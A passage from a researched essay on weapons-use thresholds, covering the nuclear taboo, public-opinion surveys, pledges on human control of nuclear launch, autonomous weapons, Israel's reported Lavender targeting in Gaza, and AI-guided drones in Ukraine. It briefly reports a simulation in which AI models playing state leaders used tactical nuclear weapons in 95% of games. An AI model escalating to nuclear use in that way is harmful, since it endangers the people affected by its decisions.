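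In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) argues that nuclear weapons are different because everybody treats them as different, not because of the damage they do. By about 1960, he points out, engineers could make a nuclear weapon less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Officials who opposed small nuclear weapons argued that once an army had used any, it would find no natural place to stop. Some people applied the principle even to peaceful explosions. When somebody proposed in the 1970s to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in caverns, Schelling saw experts dismiss the idea unanimously without feeling any need to give reasons.

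Borders work the same way. During the Korean War, Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched down briefly at North Korean airstrips before bombing American targets. The raids therefore counted as starting in Korea, and the United States never bombed the airbases in China. The landings had no military purpose, but an aircraft had either flown from Korea or it had not, so both sides could observe the limit.

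One recent simulation gives a mild reason to think that a nuclear war might stop at small weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played the leaders of rival states in a crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached the point of strategic nuclear threats. But the models treated strategic attack as a separate and catastrophic step, and rarely chose it. This is weak evidence about what frightened governments would do, because the models had nothing to lose and may have learned the distinction from human strategists.

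### A taboo or a habit of caution

Scholars disagree about why the line has held. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that many leaders and citizens came to see using nuclear weapons as so wrong that they often did not consider it. Others, including T. V. Paul, describe a tradition that leaders keep out of prudence, because they worry about retaliation, their reputation and setting a precedent that other states might follow.

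Both accounts predict restraint most of the time. They differ when a nuclear weapon would be very useful against an enemy that cannot retaliate, because a prudent leader might then use it and one who felt the taboo would not.

The historical record partly supports each of them. In 1953, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained of a taboo and wanted to remove it. Two years later Eisenhower said that against strictly military targets he saw no reason not to use the weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". So the inhibition already existed, but two of the people best placed to break it did not seem to share it. By 1964 President Johnson was describing nuclear use as "a political decision of the highest order" and counting the 19 years that had passed without it. Schelling takes this to mean that the long period of non-use had become worth protecting.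 He also points out that the Soviet Union apparently never considered using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, even though it lost the war to an enemy that had none. That looks more like a taboo, though Afghan guerrillas also offered few targets worth a nuclear weapon.

Surveys can test the difference more directly. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90% chance of success. The conventional attack had a 90% chance in some versions of the story, 70% in others and 45% in the rest.

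When a nuclear and a conventional attack were equally likely to work, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional attack had only a 45% chance of success, about 51% did. Most people therefore gave the line against nuclear use some weight, but about a third of the public seems to have been willing to cross it for a better chance of success. People who opposed nuclear use did so more out of prudence than taboo, since they mostly feared a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

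Later experiments found similar attitudes in harsher scenarios. War on the Rocks describes one by Sagan and Valentino in which the United States is at war with Iran and can either invade, risking 20,000 American deaths, or launch a nuclear strike that kills 100,000 Iranian civilians. When they added a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power, 41.1% accepted the deal and 40.3% still preferred the nuclear strike. Lawfare reports experiments in the United States and India in which support for nuclear use ranged from 37% to 54%, even when a foreign country launched the attack.

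None of the targets in the *Lawfare* experiments had nuclear weapons, and the Syrian laboratory was still building its first, so these surveys provide little evidence of how people would feel if the enemy could retaliate. The public does not order nuclear strikes, but its views matter somewhat because leaders respond to them. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. The surveys suggest that a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons in a case like these would meet less resistance at home than Tannenwald's account implies.

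### Whether people react to the weapon or to the damage

A threshold can be based on the means of attack, as the nuclear one is, or on effects, such as killing civilians. If people cared only about effects, a line around any particular technology would be hard to maintain. For a 2019 article on escalation, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 1,000 Americans to test whether people care only about effects.

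Researchers had people read about an attack on an American power plant and asked what kind of retaliation they would support. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider, 2018) sets out the nine scenarios, which combine three means of attack (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, deaths and nuclear fallout). The researchers could therefore compare, for example, a hack and an airstrike that both caused fallout.

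People were more reluctant to retaliate for a cyberattack than for other kinds of attack, even when the casualties or costs were the same, as the two researchers explain in Good Authority. Many would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an airstrike, according to Marks (2019) in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*. Nobody is sure why. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study, makes the gap harder to explain because it notes that cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects.

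This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to draw a line around AI, because it shows that people distinguish between means of attack that cause equal harm. But the survey's respondents knew which means the attacker had used, and the victim of a real attack may not know whether AI was involved. The difference also works against a prohibition, because people treated the newer, digital means as less serious than bombs, so an attacker might expect to get away with more by using it.

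### What AI lacks in general

*Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2019) lists features that make a threshold strong, including agreed definitions, precedent and acts done in the open. A threshold therefore needs much the same things as a no-first-use pledge, namely a difference in kind and acts that both sides can see. A threshold also grows stronger with age, since each year of restraint gives both sides more reason to expect another.

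AI in general falls short on every count, as it did for a pledge. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, shows how gradual the increase is even within nuclear command. An officer there probably writes reports with software that suggests the end of a word, and nobody objects. AI could also do the following, roughly in order of how much depends on it:

- predict which missile parts are about to fail
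- plan a cruise missile's flight path before any conflict
- combine readings from several sensors to spot an incoming attack
- recommend options to a commander during a war
- decide to launch

Almost everybody accepts an officer using AI software and rejects letting AI decide on a launch, but no step in between is so much larger than the others that two enemies would independently choose to stop there. A 5-kiloton limit on the yield of nuclear weapons has the same problem. Outsiders also could not see most of the steps toward an AI launch decision, and armed forces have already taken some of them.

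States could avoid the problem by basing the line on an attack's effects. Schneider suggests that the United States try to deter cyberattacks that have violent effects on its citizens, infrastructure or nuclear forces. Such a rule would cover attacks by AI agents as well as by human hackers. It may well be more sensible, but it is not a threshold for AI, because it would restrict the effects of an attack however much or little AI the attacker used.

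The remaining possibility is a line around one particular use. Governments and legislators have proposed at least three.

### A human decision to use nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already made similar commitments. This line comes closest of those proposed to a difference in kind rather than of degree, because a person either makes the launch decision or doesn't.

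The promise was also easy to make. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls it "low-hanging fruit" because leaders would be least willing to hand over this decision. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes the same point and adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

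The record is good but not perfect. According to Ford, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes and contact with the General Staff was lost. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes officers in a bunker who would still have made the final decision. If that is right, Perimeter stopped just short of fully automatic launch.

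Only insiders could see a breach. Lin argues that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without examining the code it is running, and that a state could easily disguise that code. The difficulty of checking matters less here than it would for a weapon that states want to use, because a leader who doesn't want to hand over the decision will keep the promise even if nobody can check.

The temptation is to automate the steps before the decision. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the president. A human would still decide, but would know only what the system had reported. The 2022 US commitment seems to rule this out, since it requires a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. Ford sees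 another temptation once a full-scale nuclear war has begun. A government trying to destroy enemy missiles before they launch might prefer a machine's speed, and would probably give the 2024 statement little weight.

It is unclear whether the two countries have since extended the line. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Bessent's version would apply to every airstrike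 that AI helped to plan. China's is broader still and could mean almost anything. A focal point requires at least that both governments describe the same line, as they did in 2024.

### Machines that attack people without approval

Many governments and campaigners want to prohibit weapons that select and attack people without a human approving each attack. Removing that approval also looks like a difference in kind. Schneider lists the distinction between manned and unmanned systems as an existing threshold, and many people see a machine that chooses whom to kill as a further and worse step.

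But armed forces have been letting machines do something like this for a long time. Ford gives the example of a warship's close-range guns, which a crew can switch to automatic when missiles are approaching. He also counts the landmine as a crude autonomous weapon, because people set the conditions and the mine then goes off by itself. Anti-personnel mines have been killing people this way for more than a century. To claim that the line has never been crossed, negotiators would have to define it more narrowly, perhaps as machines that search for people and recognise them. Drones in Ukraine may already have crossed that line.

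Human approval can also be more or less thorough. Ford cites a report that an American targeting system lets one operator approve as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. A state could reduce that to five seconds and still claim that a human had approved every attack.

Unlike soldiers under a gas attack, people hit by a drone could rarely tell whether a rule against autonomous targeting had been broken, because the explosion does the same damage whether or not a person chose the target. A defender who has jammed every radio link and is still hit has some reason to suspect that the drone was autonomous, but a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also have got through. The best evidence would be in the attacker's own records.

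Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts particular conventional weapons, such as blinding lasers. The current group of experts had until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single military power can block the result. But in December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks, and three voted against. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. Most governments seem to want a line, but those that would have to give up the most useful weapons have not agreed where to draw it.

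### AI that builds better AI

Some American legislators would draw the line at development. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) reports that Casar has since said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) is a priority for the next Congress.

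The objection in Reason's headline is the usual one to a line proposed late. If the definition covers systems already on sale, there is no record of restraint to build on. The narrower ban has a similar problem, because developers already use AI to write the code that trains new models. A model might next run the experiments, then choose them, then design its successor, with people checking less at each stage. A ban could cover only development with no human involvement, but a company could comply by having somebody click "approve" once a week.

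The company's own staff and any outside evaluators it let in would see a breach. A foreign government would see only a busy data centre and, some months later, a better model, which talented engineers might equally have produced. The temptation to cross the line is also far greater than with nuclear launch, because every developer would like its research to go faster, while no president wants a computer to decide on a nuclear war. Developers would also suspect their rivals of cheating if they suddenly pulled ahead.

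But a law inside one country does not need a focal point. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is no more natural than one of 45, but it works well enough because the police can measure speed and fine drivers. Congress could set an equally arbitrary limit on the share of AI research a model may do, and give inspectors access to the records. No authority above the United States and China can enforce a limit on them. They could keep to an arbitrary one only if they negotiated it and each could measure what the other's laboratories were doing.

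## AI targeting and drones in Ukraine and Gaza

A no-first-use pledge or a use threshold assumes there was a time before anyone used the weapon. For the atomic bomb, that time ended on 6 August 1945, and President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima about sixteen hours later. Nobody can give such a date for military AI. Israel had the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone, in the 1990s. According to a UN panel, drones capable of attacking without an operator may have pursued retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, though it is unclear whether they were acting on their own. In May 2021 the Israeli army used a new system in Gaza to find commanders of Hamas missile squads, but few people outside Israel heard of such systems until 2024. None of these events changed how governments thought about war the way Hiroshima did, and armies in both Gaza and Ukraine made AI part of their daily routine without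 such a turning point.

### How Israeli officers reportedly chose whom to bomb

Much of what outsiders know about Gaza comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous, told him about a program called Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. A related system, the Gospel, marks buildings. By their account, the process for people went like this early in the war:

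1. The army gathered surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, lists clues that a system of this kind could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones.
2. Lavender looked for features that known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common. It then gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
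3. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names.
4. An officer approved each target. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each, just to check that the person was a man, since the groups have no women in their military wings.
5. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a target had gone home. If the estimated number of civilian deaths was within the limit, aircraft bombed the house, usually at night.

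The officers said Lavender had at first been only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers rely on the list. Two of the officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, where previously it had allowed none. It preferred unguided bombs for these targets because guided ones were expensive and scarce.

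### Why the army wanted a faster supply of targets

Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. Israel's AI produces 100 targets a day, according to a headline in The Conversation.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the Gaza war. Kochavi's successor, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved. After 35 days of fighting, on 10 November 2023, the army put its total at 15,000 targets, more than double the number it had struck in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

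That works out at 750 targets a day for the first two days and about 410 a day afterwards, compared with fewer than 150 a day in 2014. In the opening days the army was probably working through a list it had drawn up in peacetime. The list was a kind of reserve, but once it ran out, the army could attack only as fast as it found or approved new targets. Even deterring Hamas seems to have depended on using force, since one officer said that the army toppled evacuated high-rises purely for "deterrence".

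### The army's denial

The army rejects most of this account. In a statement that The Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army says that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people whom officers may attack. It denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It says that its directives require analysts to verify every target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of every strike, and that most of its munitions are precision-guided.

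Part of the army's denial is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the colonel who led Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that did almost exactly what the army denies doing. It learned the features of known militants, rated other Palestinians by their similarity to them, and left officers to set a threshold. He added that people made the final decisions. In November 2023 the army also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a magazine article archived in the AI Incident Database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny producing targets on a large scale with digital technology.

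The serious disagreement is about the fourth step, the human check. Both accounts could be partly true if the directives required an independent examination and officers under pressure skipped it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the tools were more about speed than accuracy, but says nobody can fully test the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

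### What later investigations added

A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, traced the programme's history back about a decade. It found that senior officers had argued for years before the war about the quality of AI-produced intelligence and whether anyone scrutinised the recommendations enough. This supports Abraham's account with reporting from a different newsroom. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the army was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, describes another use of AI, a large facial recognition programme at checkpoints in Gaza.

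In 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters would be about 17% of the dead. Common Dreams reports that the army confirmed the database exists but disputed the figures. This share is a poor measure of Lavender's accuracy, because many of the dead were never on any list but lived near someone who was. The database would also omit fighters the army could not name.

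Abraham returned to the subject in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a film whose title is the army's abbreviation for collateral damage. In an article about the film, *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, mostly intelligence officers. One described hundreds of cases in which he had listened to a family at home and then cleared the strike. Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional. The film is not fully independent of the earlier reports, in which Abraham had already published some of the same testimony.

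The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* argues that calculating civilian deaths before a strike is not evidence of wanting them. It quotes Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, who says the software helps planners reduce harm, for example by choosing a direction of attack that leaves neighbouring buildings outside the blast. It also notes that, even in Abraham's 2024 report, approval of a target still depended on a collateral damage check.

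An estimate of civilian deaths protects civilians only if it is accurate and the limit is low. If officers may accept 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, they can approve a strike that the same estimate would have ruled out in an earlier war. The 2024 investigation also reported that the software miscounted the people in each house. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The army maintains that its targeting is lawful.

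### What the drones in Ukraine do for themselves

In Ukraine, AI mostly helps soldiers find targets and fly the last part of an attack. Software scans reconnaissance video and marks what look like vehicles or positions, and analysts check the results. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that the technology on attack drones amounts to "task-level autonomy". He lists automatic tracking, assisted navigation, guidance in the final approach, and locking on to a target by sight.

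Jamming is the main reason for automating the final approach. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its camera over a radio link, and the enemy tries to jam the link near the target. With automated guidance, the pilot selects the target on the screen while the link still works. Software then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it, so the drone can finish the attack after losing contact.

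CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, found that software could recognise targets from about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and 1 km in 36. The longer range lets the pilot hand control to the software earlier, before the worst of the jamming.

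The pilot still normally decides what to attack. In an interview for GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said that neither side had yet deployed "killer robots". Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line because the army is short of soldiers. Somebody further back can still control these machines, so their use does not show that they choose their own targets.

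### How many drones, and how often they hit

Nearly every figure about these drones comes from someone with an interest in promoting them. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones carried out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov helped to build Ukraine's drone programme and was calling for an "Army of Robots". His figure also counts strikes rather than damage, and a small drone does less damage than a large bomb. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, estimated in early 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides.

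StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026) claims that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 troops. That would be about one hit every 13 seconds. Counts like this usually come from Ukraine's forces, whose units have a reason to overcount because they earn points towards new equipment by recording hits on video. Even if the true number is half as large, drone strikes are as ordinary in this war as artillery fire was in earlier ones.

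Human pilots probably flew most of those drones all the way to the target, at least until recently. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, or 0.5% of its drone purchases, which implies a total of about 2 million. She thought the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance, but it may not have achieved that.

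CSIS puts the success rate at 10–20% for drones under manual control and 70–80% for those with automated guidance. At the middle of each range, a unit needs nearly seven manually controlled drones for each hit, compared with about 1.3 guided ones. If half of all drones had automated guidance, the average success rate would triple from 15% to 45%. Breaking Defense expected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which on these numbers would also require Ukraine to buy more drones.

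The success rates are rough. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but it looks larger in CSIS's own ranges. CSIS also counts a strike within a reasonable radius of the target as a success. Bondar once advised the Ukrainian government, and any figures from developers or military units would come from people who want to sell the technology or get more of it. Still, an improvement is easy to believe, because a drone that can keep steering after it loses its link should hit more often than one that cannot.

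### A lead that needs constant renewal

An advantage in the war in Ukraine can disappear quickly. When jamming cut ordinary radio links, engineers changed frequencies, guided some drones through fibre-optic cable and gave others software to steer them on the final approach. Soldiers then used decoys and camouflage to fool the software. CSIS says that recognition models need continuous updates with battlefield data to stay accurate. Changing a frequency or retraining a model may take only weeks, while developing a new engine or airframe usually takes longer.

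The contest over Ukraine's cities has followed the same pattern. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia stepped up its attacks with conventional and jet-powered drones while Ukraine developed interceptor drones. Jrather than propeller-driven models, the jets are faster and so harder to catch. On 28 August 2026 Russia sent 96 strike drones, 70% of them jet-powered, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). A month later Ukraine was shooting down 55% of the jets, according to *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026), which also reports that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. The source for this plan is President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who was citing Russian documents and has reason to stress the threat to his allies.

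At a 55% interception rate, Russia has to launch about 222 jet drones to get 100 through. If Ukraine raised the rate to 80%, Russia would need 500. Both sides therefore keep improving the machines and building more of them. Ukraine was launching more than 300 long-range drones a day at Russia in August, and Zelenskyy wanted 1,000. A nuclear threat, by contrast, could survive many improvements in the other side's defences, because a defence that stopped 55% of a large nuclear attack would still leave the country in ruins.

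In the model of when to use a capability, guidance software has low persistence (*P*), because an army that saved it for six months would face new camouflage and new jamming. Each attack has a mixed effect on *S*, the software's chance of surviving use. It gives the enemy wreckage to examine and a reason to adapt, but it also gives the attacker video for training the next version. An army that waited would miss that video, while its enemy would keep learning from every other weapon on the battlefield. Holding the software back would make sense mainly for a feature the enemy could not otherwise anticipate, and only for a short time.

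### Small errors, repeated thousands of times

If 10% of a list of 37,000 people is wrong, about 3,700 of those listed do not belong to an armed group's military wing. They make up 0.16% of the roughly 2.26 million Gaza residents who are not members. Because a system assesses the whole population, it could correctly leave 99.8% of these residents off the list and still mark thousands by mistake.

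The 10% error rate may be an underestimate. Officers told +972 Magazine that they lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. The people this added had scored lower for resemblance to militants, so the proportion of mistakes among them was probably higher. The system sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. But the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and the number it did attack is not public.

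An officer who approves 40 targets a day from a list with a 10% error rate should expect four mistakes. The chance of making none that day is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The 20-second check would miss most of the mistakes because it only confirmed that the target was male, and most people the system confused with militants were men. One of the officers said that the army treated mistakes "statistically", as an acceptable proportion of a large number.

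Even with this many targets, a longer review was possible. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working eight hours a day could check them in about nine working weeks. That would have slowed the bombing considerably, but an army could have arranged it, so the short review seems to have been chosen for speed.

Targeting errors in Ukraine matter less where drones attack trenches and vehicles with few civilians nearby. A drone that locks on to a tree wastes a cheap machine. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in one place and terrible in another, and counting how often an army uses AI does not measure that difference.

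### Rules that follow practice

According to the officers, the army changed its rules in Gaza during the bombing. They said it approved reliance on Lavender after two weeks, raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and moved the threshold for marking someone as a target according to how many targets commanders wanted. Ben Daniel, who considers the war a genocide, argues that the laws of war are poorly suited to such a campaign because they examine attacks one at a time, so thousands of strikes could each look defensible even if the total harm was appalling. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths.

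Ukraine has a different reason to act before the rules are ready. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, discusses how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. A government facing invasion is unlikely to give up a drone that hits several times as often while diplomats negotiate, and Ukraine's restraint would not bind Russia.

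Nuclear rules also came after use. The United States had bombed two cities before anyone negotiated a test ban or a limit on missiles, but negotiators then had decades in which no one used nuclear weapons in war. Battlefield AI is in constant use, and the way armies use it may change before a rule takes effect. Every month of use also gives armies more equipment and habits that they would have to give up.

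### Ordinary weapons with better software

Some would say these systems have little to do with advanced AI. Lavender's users describe it as scoring people by their resemblance to examples, a method banks have long used to detect fraud. Heat-seeking missiles have steered themselves to aircraft since the 1950s. The guidance software in a cheap drone has to recognise a vehicle and follow it for half a minute, but it could not plan a campaign or find a flaw in an enemy's network.

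Israel used conventional explosives in Gaza. Goodfriend (2024), in *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, writes that the destruction recalled an "analog era" of war, with more explosives dropped than the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs contained. People decided that junior militants were worth bombing at home and set how many of their neighbours could die. When Halevi told Netanyahu that he lacked approved targets, the prime minister reportedly replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. With that attitude, the government might have destroyed much of Gaza without Lavender, as air forces destroyed German and Japanese cities in the 1940s without computers to select targets.

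This objection seems right about how much AI added to the destruction, which nobody has separated from the effect of looser rules. But it does not identify a first use of military AI. If anything, it makes one harder to find, because the software improved in small steps from weapons that armies already had, and nobody asks states to promise not to be the first to fire a guided missile.

The evidence from Ukraine and Gaza is least reliable when applied to a different kind of AI. Neither war shows what a government would do with a system that could disable a rival's air defences or nuclear forces in one attack, since none of the armies had one. They used AI daily partly because no single use achieved much. A government with a system that could settle a war at once would face a different choice.

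## Nuclear alert levels, de-alerting and AI systems that are always on

American missile crews work around the clock, as drone crews in Ukraine do, but they have never fired a nuclear missile in war. They keep their missiles on alert, ready to launch soon after an order. A missile's alert level is how long it would take to launch, from minutes for one in a silo to weeks for one whose warhead is in a depot.

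Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states owned 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The states had deployed 4,012 of these with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. Nearly all the high-alert warheads belonged to Russia and the United States, and the rest to France and Britain. China and India may occasionally have put some on high alert too. Outsiders can no longer check the American and Russian numbers against official declarations, because New START has expired.

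Keeping nuclear weapons on alert is mainly a way to prevent them from being destroyed before their owner can retaliate. In the model of when to use a capability, alert raises *P*, the chance that an unused weapon still works in the next period. A bomber waiting on a runway can take off before enemy missiles arrive, and its commanders can call it back if the alarm was false. A missile in a silo can't move, so the only way to save it from an incoming warhead is to launch it, and nobody can call it back after that.

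### From detection to order

Firing after detecting an attack but before it lands is called launch on warning. A Russian land-based missile would reach the United States in just under 30 minutes. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, describe what would have to happen in that time:

1. Crews at early-warning centres identify the attack, judge whether it is real and report it.
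2. Senior commanders tell the president what the options for retaliation are and what each would do.
3. The president decides. Brown and Lewis cite an estimate that this leaves "at most twelve minutes".
4. Crews carry out the order, which takes about 2 minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines.

Russia may have less time. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) noted that American, British and French submarines cruised about 3,200 km from Moscow. Russian procedures therefore allowed less than 15 minutes to detect an attack, decide what to do and pass on the order, with a few minutes for each step.

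For decades, officials have doubted the wisdom of launch on warning. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) include a 1979 memorandum by William Odom, a White House security aide, who wanted to cancel the option. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" and noted that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. The Defense Department supported the option because it expected deterrence to be stronger with it. The policy under Ronald Reagan was to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, without relying on it irrevocably.

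Both sides had a point, as the inequality for deterrence shows. An attacker who suspects that the silos will be empty expects a smaller gain, *B*, from attacking them. But a country that might fire on a false alarm also raises *q*, the chance that its rival will be hit even if it does nothing. The threat stops deterring as *q* approaches *p*, the chance that an attack will be punished.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

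On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. They knew that one missile from an American submarine in those waters could drop eight warheads on Moscow within 15 minutes. According to Blair and colleagues, the warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose "nuclear briefcase", from which he could order a launch, was activated in an emergency for the first time. When the rocket's stages separated, it looked as if there might be several missiles. After about eight minutes, officers worked out that the rocket was heading far out to sea. It was a scientific probe to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

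Blair and colleagues treat this as a near miss, since the officers reached their conclusion only a few minutes before the deadline for a response. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, report the opposite view, that the system worked properly because the leadership raised readiness while it checked. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, thinks a rapid nuclear response was unlikely because Russia had no reason to expect an attack that day. But he also cites the physicist Theodore Postol's point that a single missile was not obviously harmless, because the rocket's path crossed an area where a nuclear explosion could have blinded Russia's radars to missiles coming from the United States.

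The Russians correctly concluded that the rocket was not an attack, but they needed about eight minutes. If it had been harder to track, Yeltsin might have had to decide whether to retaliate without knowing what it was. In a crisis, he would also have had more reason to believe the alarm.

### Slowing down a launch

De-alerting means taking reversible steps that lengthen the time needed to launch. If Russia's missiles had taken a day to prepare, the officers would have had a day, 180 times the eight minutes they needed. Blair and colleagues proposed different steps for different weapons.

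| Measure | What crews would do to reverse it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pin open the switches that let silo missiles ignite | Enter each silo, take out the pin and close the switch | Hours to days, by Karas's estimate for a disabled ignition system |
| Remove the warheads and store them | Bring the warheads back and refit them | Weeks |
| Keep submarines at sea on modified alert | Prepare the launch tubes, for example by removing flood plates | About 18 hours |

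If a state removes the warheads from its missiles, the time needed to put them back depends on the number of missiles. Karas estimates hours to days for one missile, but weeks to months for tens or hundreds. Blair and colleagues also wanted to put all American missile submarines at sea on modified alert and extend their preparation time to at least 24 hours. This would have been the smallest change, because about half of those submarines were already on modified alert while they travelled to their stations.

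They argued that the United States could begin alone, and they expected Russia to follow. After taking every step they proposed, the United States would still have had six submarines at sea with up to 576 warheads, which they considered ample for a second strike.

De-alerting has a precedent. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers off the alert they had kept for decades, along with 450 silo missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. It took only a few days, and a week later Mikhail Gorbachev deactivated more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. However, the American missiles were due to be scrapped under a treaty anyway. The bombers were the only weapons the United States took off alert and meant to keep, and it could do without them on alert because it still had submarines that nobody could find.

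In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but this changed very little because a commander could reload the target coordinates within seconds.

### Karas's five criteria and the race to re-alert

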